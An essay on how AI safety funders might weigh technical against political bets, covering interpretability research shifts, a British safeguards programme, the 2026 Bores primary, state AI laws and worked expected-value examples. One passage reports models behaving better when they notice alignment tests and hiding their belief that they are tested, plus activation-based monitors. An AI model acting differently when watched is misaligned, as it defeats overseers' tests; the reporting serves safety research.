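The same evidence makes some preparation for an early arrival less useful. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when Forethought published its estimates, but in December 2026 it is about one year away, barely enough time to hire and train a new research team. Work for that scenario now mostly means deploying existing safeguards, writing detailed plans around methods that already work, and helping the people who would make decisions inside companies and governments. An experienced engineer or congressional adviser can do this work, but a first-year student usually can't and may have more influence if AI takes another decade to arrive.

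Funders don't have to make such a stark choice, because some early work will also be useful later. A team that tests today's models for sabotage can move on to new problems if AI takes longer than expected. Other work has to start early because it takes years to have an effect. Forethought gives as examples reaching out to students, building a safety community in China and supporting candidates for state office who might later hold national power. A funder who expects full automation in 2028 can still set aside some money for this work, because the years lost by not starting in 2026 can't be recovered if automation doesn't arrive until 2040.

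## How technical and policy bets have turned out

Fast progress in AI has changed what some leading safety researchers work on. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a shift towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, and at about the same time a British government programme dropped one of its three main parts.

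These changes don't fit the idea that technical work is the low-variance choice. Researchers who set out to explain an entire neural network took on a project at least as likely to fail as most lobbying. The results of policy work vary just as much, from a losing $15 million election campaign to a state law that companies now have to obey.

### Giving up on full understanding

Interpretability researchers used to hope for a nearly complete account of how a neural network works. They would break the network into parts that people can understand and describe how the parts interact. Developers could then check whether a model was deceiving them without relying on anything it told them. This was the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team for years, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

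In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's team explained why it had given up the same goal. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that approximate a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers hope that each feature will mean something to a person. The approximation always has some error, so researchers measured progress by how much they reduced it. The error did fall, but nobody knew how small it needed to be.

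Nanda and colleagues learned more when they tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that detectors built from the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The team concluded that the method was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

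They still describe full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and don't want everyone to stop working on it. Neel Nanda was blunter, telling Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

This failure was mild. It took up a lot of skilled people's time, but it didn't turn a political party against AI safety or leave a bad law in force. Ambitious interpretability has a wide range of possible results, most of them good.

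### What smaller projects have achieved

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's usual alignment tests. The model had become better at noticing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between two contrasting prompts, then subtracted that difference during testing. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test, and the rate rose to about 8%.

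Nanda and colleagues use this case to argue for modest methods. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than a single pair of prompts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general tool that Anthropic has since built. One copy of a language model describes a pattern of internal activity in words. A second copy tries to reconstruct the pattern from that description alone, and training rewards both copies for a close reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

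A critic's essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given description, and that the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. Such checks are reassuring for an audit, but much harder to do for a monitor that runs all day.

Lindsey gives several reasons to concentrate on this kind of work now. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers who read only the written reasoning will miss more. AI systems, including Claude, have also taken part in incidents, some involving cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although Lindsey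 says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

These projects are safe bets in that they are likely to achieve something within a year or two, but it is less clear how much they lower the risk of catastrophe. When a test result moves from 0% to 8%, the company learns that its tests were misleading, though the model itself is no safer. The benefit depends on whether the company then retrains the model, delays the release or carries on as before.

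### Is the ambitious bet really lost?

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), an OpenAI researcher's personal view, disputes that full understanding is out of reach. It compares practical methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. You can't tell when such a fix will stop working, because you don't know why it works. The paper argues that real understanding is more likely to carry over to future models, which may be very different from today's.

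Gao also points to progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model using more than two dozen of its attention heads, the parts that move information between words. At 64 channels per head, that was over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though the models were trained from scratch to be easy to interpret. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised.

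Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, made a bolder challenge in October 2026. A famous neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both cats and cars, and many researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron. That belief was a major reason for building sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence, and that the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the model's design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

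Some researchers were thrilled and others unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary. Cammarata also calls the essay's claim a working hypothesis. If it is right, two of the best-known interpretability teams turned away from the ambitious goal just as that goal was becoming easier to reach.

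Nanda and colleagues have a way to explore new ideas without betting years on each one. They aim to find out within two weeks whether a direction shows promise, and drop it if it doesn't. Suppose a team tries 26 ideas in a year and each has an independent 10% chance of leading somewhere. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.9²⁶ ≈ 94%

A series of long shots can therefore be fairly safe if each one is quick to test. But a two-week trial would lead researchers to drop a programme that looks unpromising for years before it succeeds. One commenter on Gao's essay expects ambitious interpretability to be like that, and thinks "promising" should mean that it could produce useful results after ten years of work. Biomedical scientists with long, flexible funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute also took four or five years to outperform their peers.

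The companies' decisions may not suit other funders. Anthropic's team can study private models and investigate real incidents, but most university groups can't. Small models whose internals anyone can examine are a better subject for outsiders. When large teams leave an approach, it also becomes more neglected, so the next researcher to join may contribute more.

### Safeguarded AI

In early 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds high-risk research, published its plan for Safeguarded AI. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical areas with mathematical guarantees about its behaviour.

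The programme had three technical areas. The first would build tools for describing the world and the safety requirements precisely enough to prove things about them. The second would develop AI systems that could use those tools, and the third would apply the results. In June 2025 ARIA was looking for one team to lead the main phase of the second area, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

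Five months later ARIA dropped that plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it explained that ordinary frontier AI had improved faster than expected. Specialised systems no longer seemed worth the investment, because general-purpose models might soon be able to use the tools themselves. ARIA put more effort into the tools instead. It later moved the programme's applications towards cybersecurity, and Nora Ammann succeeded David Dalrymple as programme director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the core mission as unchanged.

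This was not simply a failure. A company about to sell specialised AI systems would have lost its market, but a funder who only wants the problem solved doesn't lose in the same way if somebody else solves part of it. The revised programme could even be a better bet, since the tools might now work with the most capable models available.

But the change shows how a technical plan can depend on a forecast. The people running the programme could have been right about the mathematics and still designed the wrong project because they misjudged how quickly other people's AI would improve. AI researchers now have to expect events to overtake their plans, as political campaigners already do.

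### The Bores campaign

The most expensive political bet on AI in 2026 was on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models.

Two networks of super PACs fought over his candidacy. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

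Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) instead puts the combined figure at $21.3 million, about 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. *The Flood* (Leicht, July 2026), an essay on AI money in politics, puts spending for Bores alone at $19 million.

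The industry spent $8 million to defeat a supporter of AI safety. Leading the Future got the result it wanted but may not have caused it, since Leicht describes Lasher as the presumptive nominee from the start. Lasher, who won, also campaigned on AI safety.

Leicht thinks the fight was bad for AI policy anyway. It raised Bores's profile, but politicians also learned from it that taking a position on AI could bring millions of dollars in attack ads. Congressional leaders have encouraged members to avoid taking a stand, and some candidates refuse to discuss the subject. Political operatives reply that leaving Bores undefended would have been worse, because Leading the Future might then have gained a reputation for ending the careers of people who crossed it, as the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake did in 2024.

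Sledge's reporting suggests that the industry backed off. After the primaries, the AI super PACs cut their spending sharply, and as of late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. This is some evidence for the operatives' view, but voters' anger about data centres and jobs may explain the pullback better. In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

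### Winning a race and reducing the risk

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, and neither of the two networks gained much. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, its largest outlay in a competitive general election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Both networks backed candidates from both parties, and most of the Republicans they supported in the closest races lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. In October, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

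A super PAC can easily improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in about 92% of its races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election budget of about $10 million on safe seats.

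Spending on candidates who are already expected to win is very low-variance. It may buy some goodwill from future members of Congress, but the win rate doesn't measure how much. Similarly, if an evaluations team runs only the tests it knows will work, its success rate doesn't measure how useful those tests are.

A lost race can also be worth more than a won one. Suppose that having Bores in Congress instead of Lasher would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 basis points, and that Public First's money raised his chance of winning by 15 percentage points. The expected benefit from the seat is:

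0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 basis points

Suppose Leicht is right that the fight scared politicians away from AI safety, and that this raised the risk by 0.1 basis points. The campaign then did more harm than good on average. If it instead discouraged the industry from attacking other candidates and lowered the risk by 0.1 basis points, it was worthwhile even though Bores lost. These numbers are invented, but the effect on other politicians could plausibly matter more than winning the seat, and nobody has measured that effect.

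### Laws that last and laws that wait

Advocates have had clearer successes in state legislatures. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious AI safety bill, which looked like a serious defeat. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

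New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it isn't due to take effect until January 2027. Bores, who co-wrote the law, lost his race before it applied to any company.

Congress could still override both laws. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would turn the most ambitious state rules into federal ones and make them easier to enforce. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan because of that exchange.

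Leicht, who liked the draft, sees this as a bet that the safety movement's position will improve with time. Advocates can hope for a better deal later as the public grows more worried about AI. The bet may be reasonable, but it depends heavily on when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose the current deal would lower the risk by 5 basis points, and waiting gives a 60% chance of a deal that would lower it by 10. Waiting then lowers the risk by an expected 6 basis points and looks like the better choice. If there is also a one-in-three chance that the better deal would come too late to matter, the expected reduction from waiting falls to 4 basis points, which is less than the current deal offers.

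Passing a law doesn't guarantee a lower risk either, because a company can publish a safety plan that commits it to very little. Still, SB 53 applies to every large developer that does business in California, whether or not its leaders care about safety, while a research result can't force a careless company to do anything. That is why one successful law can be worth a long series of failed campaigns, and why the results of policy work vary so widely.

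### Why funders hold back from advocacy

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that drafted a bill to license the most advanced AI systems, closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money, before anyone had voted on the bill. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in a series of essays that AI governance funders pay for too much research and too little advocacy, partly because few grantmakers have worked in politics. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a similar case for moving money into advocacy. Green-Lowe's group would have benefited from such a shift, but he may still be right.

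The law explains some of the imbalance. In the United States, private foundations generally can't earmark grants for lobbying. Public charities can do a limited amount of lobbying but can't support candidates. Social welfare organisations can lobby without limit, but donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxes. These rules determine which funds a funder can use, but they don't prevent a wealthy individual from paying for advocacy. For example, Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of the money went to elections, as Sledge reports.

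Caution is another possible explanation. Advice on AI policy careers often warns about accidental harm, and Coefficient Giving says that failed bets can have real downsides. But Coefficient Giving doesn't avoid all advocacy, since it has funded campaigns on housing, farm animals and pandemic preparedness. If caution is the reason, it must be specific to AI politics, where opponents have tens of millions of dollars and an attack on one group can hurt the others.

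Or funders may have believed in advocacy but thought the Center for AI Policy wasn't a good bet, because they doubted that Congress would license AI systems or that this group was the one to persuade it. Donors can also become sceptical through experience. Leicht writes that many early donors to the 2026 campaigns were unhappy with the results and felt they were paying for an escalating fight that mainly enriched campaign staff.

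Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart, because funders rarely publish their reasons for rejecting a proposal. But a funder who thought advocacy was promising and disliked one group could have helped start another. According to Leicht, Washington still had only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in mid-2026, and most used similar tactics. This suggests that Green-Lowe was at least partly right that advocacy was neglected, even if funders were right about the Center for AI Policy.

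### One political strategy or many

The shortage will matter more as employees of AI companies become rich when their companies go public. Leicht expects many of them to spend money on politics and fears that nearly all of it will go to a few existing groups. Those groups have bet on defending state laws and on a left-leaning coalition. If either bet fails, or voters turn against groups that look like fronts for the safety movement, most of the money could be wasted at once.

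Leicht wants "a roster of uncorrelated bets". One organisation might talk to Republicans worried about national security, another to moderates who like technology but would accept narrow rules for the most advanced AI, and a third to left-wing populists who distrust AI companies. Advocates would need to persuade several of these groups anyway to pass a bill through a divided Congress.

Such organisations take time to build, because people in Washington distrust newcomers with a lot of money and no track record. Leicht therefore suggests that established foundations start them now, and that future donors announce early what they want to support. Funders would also have to give up some control, since the experienced operatives they need are unlikely to take orders about tactics.

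Supporters of consolidation argue that politics rewards concentrated effort. They expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation, and they think no Democrat can win a majority while opposing labour unions, child safety groups and public opinion. They therefore want the movement to join that coalition and put all its effort into one strategy. Ten small groups with ten messages may achieve nothing, they argue, just as a funder can achieve nothing by giving six research teams half the money each needs.

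Leicht accepts that a group needs enough money to develop a message that works and to convince some politicians to adopt it. After that, extra money mostly goes into expensive elections, where the other side can often offset it by spending less. The Bores race is consistent with this, since Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival and lost. But it was one race, and Public First's candidate was never the favourite.

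A lot also depends on whether the bets really would be uncorrelated. Suppose one large group has a 30% chance of getting a good law passed, while three smaller groups have a 15% chance each. If the smaller groups' chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%

If all three succeed or fail together, their combined chance is only 15%, and the large group is twice as good a bet.

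Leicht hopes that open disagreement between the groups will make them look less like a coordinated influence campaign. That might work with politicians, who will deal with each group separately, but it seems less likely to work with voters. People who have just voted against data centres may not care how much the groups disagree if they learn that AI company employees fund all three. For the bets to be uncorrelated, the groups would need different donors as well as different messages.

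## One budget under different rules

Before choosing among political groups, a funder has to decide whether politics should get the money at all. Suppose the funder can afford one of four projects, which all cost the same:

- An incremental technical project, such as a better tool for catching jailbreaks, has an 80% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 1 basis point.
- An ambitious technical project, such as a method for reading any model's goals, has a 2% chance of lowering it by 100.
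- An incremental policy project, such as helping regulators write clearer rules for reporting incidents, has a 50% chance of lowering it by 2.
- An ambitious policy project, such as a campaign for a national licensing law, has a 5% chance of lowering it by 80 and a 10% chance of raising it by 15.

Otherwise nothing happens. These invented numbers illustrate which disagreements change the choice and how small they can be, but they are not evidence about whether real policy work beats real technical work.

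### Five rules and four winners

The table gives each project's value in basis points under four of the rules.

| Project | Expected value | No project with more than a 5% chance of harm | Ambitious successes a quarter as likely | Averse to making no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental technical | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Ambitious technical | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Incremental policy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
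| Ambitious policy | 2.5 | rejected | −0.5 | −2.65 |
| Winner | Ambitious policy | Ambitious technical | Incremental policy | Incremental technical |

A risk-neutral funder picks the ambitious policy project. Its possible success adds 0.05 × 80 = 4 basis points on average, and its possible harm subtracts 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, for an expected net gain of 2.5 basis points.

A funder who refuses any project with more than a 5% chance of raising the risk picks the ambitious technical project instead of that campaign. On these numbers, that choice lowers the risk by half a basis point less on average than the campaign would.

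The next funder suspects that people exaggerate the odds of ambitious projects, so it divides those projects' chances of success by four. This is cruder than correcting each estimate for its unreliability, but it moves the estimates in the same direction. The ambitious technical project's value falls to 0.5. The ambitious policy project becomes worse than doing nothing, because its chance of harm hasn't changed. Incremental policy now ranks first, although its value is the same as before.

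The last column applies Buchak's formula to the difference each project makes, squaring the probabilities. For the ambitious policy project, this gives:

−15 + (0.9² × 15) + (0.05² × 80) = −2.65

Squaring cuts the weight on success from 5% to 0.25% and nearly doubles the weight on harm, from 10% to 19%. Incremental technical work ranks first because it is the project most likely to achieve something.

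The fifth rule, aversion to bad outcomes, gives the same answer as risk neutrality if the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, the projects would lower it to 19.992%, 19.98%, 19.99% and 19.975%, in the order of the table, so ambitious policy is again the best choice.

Most people would call the incremental technical project the safe bet, but it ranks first only for the funder who minds achieving nothing. For the risk-neutral funder, even if both incremental projects were certain to succeed, the technical one would be worth 1 basis point and the policy one 2, and neither would beat the ambitious policy project.

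### Small changes that reverse the choice

Dividing by four is a severe correction, but a much milder one also changes the winner. If the funder divides the ambitious projects' chances of success by d, their values are:

ambitious policy = 4/d − 1.5

ambitious technical = 2/d

The two are equal when d is 1.33. Above that, ambitious technical work is the better bet until d reaches 2, where its value falls to 1, the same as incremental policy. So a funder should back the campaign if they think the ambitious estimates are 20% too high, back the ambitious research if they think the estimates are 50% too high, and help write the reporting rules if they think the estimates are three times too high.

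The result also depends on why the funder distrusts the estimates. If advocates are too hopeful, it makes sense to lower the chance of success and leave the chance of harm alone. But if people overestimate how much campaigns matter either way, the funder should divide both chances by d. The ambitious policy project is then worth 2.5/d and stays first until d reaches 2.5.

A funder who doesn't know the right divisor may choose a project that no one who knew it would choose. Suppose the ambitious estimates are equally likely to be accurate or four times too high. The ambitious policy project is worth 2.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, for an average of 1. The ambitious technical project averages 1.25, so the funder chooses it, although it isn't the best choice in either case.

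The campaign's lead is also sensitive to each of its other inputs. The table below changes one input at a time and compares the result with the ambitious technical project's 2 basis points.

| Input for the ambitious policy project | Assumed | Stays in first place only if |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | above 4.4% |
| Cut in risk if it succeeds | 80 basis points | above 70 |
| Chance of harm | 10% | below 13.3% |
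| Rise in risk if it does harm | 15 basis points | below 20 |

Nobody can tell a 10% chance of political backlash from a 14% chance, so the risk-neutral funder has a reason to take the 5% limit on harm seriously, as a rough defence against underestimating harm. But the limit would reject a project with a 6% chance of raising the risk by a tenth of a basis point, and accept one whose harms nobody had thought of. The ambitious technical project passes with an estimated chance of harm of zero, which is probably too low. A 5% chance of false confidence that raised the risk by 10 basis points would lower the project's value to 1.5.

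Squaring the probabilities is only one degree of caution, and smaller powers can favor different projects. Ambitious policy wins up to a power of about 1.10, ambitious technical work up to 1.22, incremental policy up to 1.47, and incremental technical work beyond that. Rethink Priorities used a question that makes these powers easier to understand: how high would the chance of saving 1,000 people have to be before you gave up saving 10 for certain?

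| Chance you would need | Project you should choose |
|---|---|
| 1% to 1.5% | Ambitious policy |
| 1.5% to 2.3% | Ambitious technical |
| 2.3% to 4.4% | Incremental policy |
| More than 4.4% | Incremental technical |

Few people know their own attitude to risk well enough to say whether their answer is 1.5% or 2.5%. A funder who wants to be "a little cautious" about making a difference could end up with any of the last three.

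### When the budget covers several projects

So far the funder has bought one project. A larger funder could buy several, and further grants for the same kind of work usually achieve less. Suppose each extra grant to one kind of project is worth half as much as the one before, and the funder can make six. The best order is:

| Grant | Kind of project | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ambitious policy | 2.5 |
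| Second | Ambitious technical | 2.0 |
| Third | Ambitious policy | 1.25 |
| Fourth | Ambitious technical | 1.0 |
| Fifth | Incremental policy | 1.0 |
| Sixth | Incremental technical | 0.8 |

Together these lower the risk by 8.55 basis points on average, while six grants for ambitious policy would lower it by 4.9. Although the funder isn't averse to risk, it pays for the safest project on the list.

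A mixture can still be best if returns fall more slowly than this. A funder with two grants should give the second to ambitious technical work if another ambitious policy grant would be worth less than 2 basis points, which is 80% of the first one's value. If it would be worth more than that, both grants should go to ambitious policy.

Harm may not shrink along with the benefits. A second campaign for the same law might add only half as much to the chance of passing it, but provoke the opposition just as much. Its value would then be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 basis points instead of 1.25. It would drop from third place to a tie for sixth, behind a first grant for every other kind of project. A funder who counts only the falling benefits would spend too much on the campaign.

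The totals also assume that the projects' results simply add up. They wouldn't if, for example, the ambitious research produced a method so expensive that companies would use it only under a licensing law.

### How published estimates compare

The projects can be compared without prices because they all cost the same. If each cost $10 million, lowering the risk by one basis point would cost $12.5 million through incremental technical work, $5 million through ambitious technical work, $10 million through incremental policy work and $4 million through ambitious policy work. A few people have published real estimates of the cost per basis point.

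One of the most detailed is for a political bet. In October 2025, eight months before Alex Bores lost his primary, Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* gave him a 20% chance of winning and estimated that $85,000 donated on the campaign's first day would add one percentage point to it. Neyman thought that having Bores in Congress would lower existential risk by about 2 basis points, and reached that figure by multiplying four guesses:

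- Wise decisions by the US government, instead of unwise ones, would lower the risk by 5 percentage points.
- Congress accounts for 10% of that.
- Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI.
- His possible later jobs, such as a cabinet post, would double the benefit.

At $85,000 a point, this works out to about $4.3 million per basis point, close to the figure for the hypothetical ambitious policy project. But if each of the four guesses is only 20% too high, their product is about twice what it should be, and a factor of two was enough to move the policy project from first place to last.

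*Epistemic spot check* tests the first half of this estimate by rebuilding Neyman's model of the election with ranges in place of single figures, and finds the structure very reasonable. For donations later in 2025, it gives a 50% chance that one percentage point costs between $36,000 and $380,000. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the cost of winning one more vote. Neyman had guessed $300, by taking a figure that experts mention casually and tripling it to allow for New York prices. The check doesn't cover the second half of the estimate, how much winning a seat in Congress would lower the risk of catastrophe, which is surely harder to work out.

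The model's treatment of harm is even thinner. Neyman took 10% off the value of donations because they might provoke more spending against Bores. *Epistemic spot check* calls that discount too low but has no evidence for a better one. Neither calculation includes the chance that the campaign would leave the world worse off. Yet according to *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman's contacts in Washington were saying by April 2026 that the attacks on Bores had begun to scare other politicians. If donations raised Bores's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, they would lower the risk by 0.4 basis points on Neyman's figures. A 10% chance of a backlash that raised the risk by 4 basis points would cancel that benefit.

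The value of a win also depends on who would win otherwise. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. If Lasher does half as much for AI safety as Bores would have done, electing Bores would have been worth half as much to donors as it would have been against an opponent indifferent to AI safety.

Neyman's two posts also give a rare estimate of how fast returns fall. In October, Neyman expected $3,500 of advertising to win about 12 votes. By April the estimate was about five, mainly because Bores had raised more than expected and outside groups were spending far more. That drop of more than half is much larger than the one needed to justify sending the second grant in the example elsewhere, although opponents' spending caused some of it.

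*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* estimates the cost-effectiveness of technical work from guesses about the whole AI safety community: that it has lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, that it has 300 to 10,000 members, and that each member costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year and has worked for three to seven years. Dividing the cost by the effect gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction, with a median of about $27 million. SoGive, which commissioned the paper, suspects that the community has achieved more with fewer people than these guesses imply, which would lower the cost per basis point.

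The median estimate is that $10 million would lower the risk by less than 0.4 basis points, so both invented technical projects look optimistic. The estimate deliberately counts only the benefits of technical research, on the grounds that such research is relatively harmless. Its source acknowledges, however, that the community's total effect may have been negative because it was involved in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

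Comparing Neyman's $4.3 million with this $27 million doesn't show that policy is six times as good. Neyman was recommending one of the best donation opportunities he had ever come across, which makes an overestimate more likely. The technical figure is an average for a whole field, including both good and bad projects.

Other estimates are even further apart. *Thresholds* quotes default settings from a Rethink Priorities model in which $8 billion to $20 billion cuts existential risk by 0.6%. If that means percentage points, each basis point costs $133 million to $333 million, not the $1.6 million to $4 million that *Thresholds* gives. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* calculates that a researcher saves about 40 years of life per year of work with low inputs and a million with median inputs, which is 25,000 times as many.

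Rethink Priorities warns against relying heavily on its model's averages. The model gives AI projects a real chance of raising the risk. When it allows for a very long future, the average value of existential risk work over 150,000 simulations can be positive on one run and negative on the next.

None of this casts doubt on whether the four projects are worth $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. At that rate, avoiding one basis point of risk is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion across the United States. Every project on the list is easily worth $10 million by this measure, even if its estimate is a thousand times too high. But the projects are competing for the same $10 million, and this comparison doesn't show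 which one should get it.

### What a funder would need to estimate

The published figures are uncertain by factors of ten or more, while a factor of 1.33 can change the winner. A funder can't hope to make every input precise, but some deserve more work than others:

- *The chance of success.* Past projects can supply this for incremental work. They say little about long shots. If a funder backs 50 projects with a 2% chance each, all of them will fail 36% of the time. If the true chance is 0.5%, all will fail 78% of the time. So 50 straight failures would only about double the odds that the lower figure is right.
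- *The cut in risk from a success, compared with what would happen otherwise.* This includes what a rival candidate would do in office, or whether an AI company would soon build the same tool itself.
- *The chance of harm and the size of the harm, as separate figures.* Technical projects need them too. A single discount for "downside" hides the figure that decides between the two ambitious projects.
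- *How far earlier estimates overshot.* The funder needs this for each kind of work, because advocates and researchers may exaggerate by different amounts.
- *How quickly extra money loses its value.* For a campaign, the funder should also ask whether the harm shrinks as fast as the benefit.
- *Whether one project needs another to succeed.* If it does, their values can't simply be added.

Funders' own forecasts would be the natural source for several of these. Coefficient Giving's internal forecasts could help with the chance of success and with overshooting, but not with the size of the benefit.

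How much a funder should mind the risk of making no difference is a question of values, and estimates can't settle it. The funder should decide this before seeing which project that decision favours.

Better estimates can be worth a lot of money. The funder who thinks the ambitious estimates are equally likely to be accurate or four times too high chooses the ambitious technical project, worth 1.25 basis points. If the funder could first learn which is true, they would choose ambitious policy if the estimates were accurate and incremental policy if they were too high, for an average of 1.75 basis points. It would be worth spending up to about $2.9 million of a $10 million budget to find out, assuming results are proportional to the money left.

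A real investigation wouldn't settle the question completely, so it would be worth less than that. But it costs almost nothing to ask a few people who have run losing campaigns how often such campaigns backfire. If their answers raised the estimated chance of harm from 10% to 14%, the risk-neutral funder should switch to the ambitious technical project.
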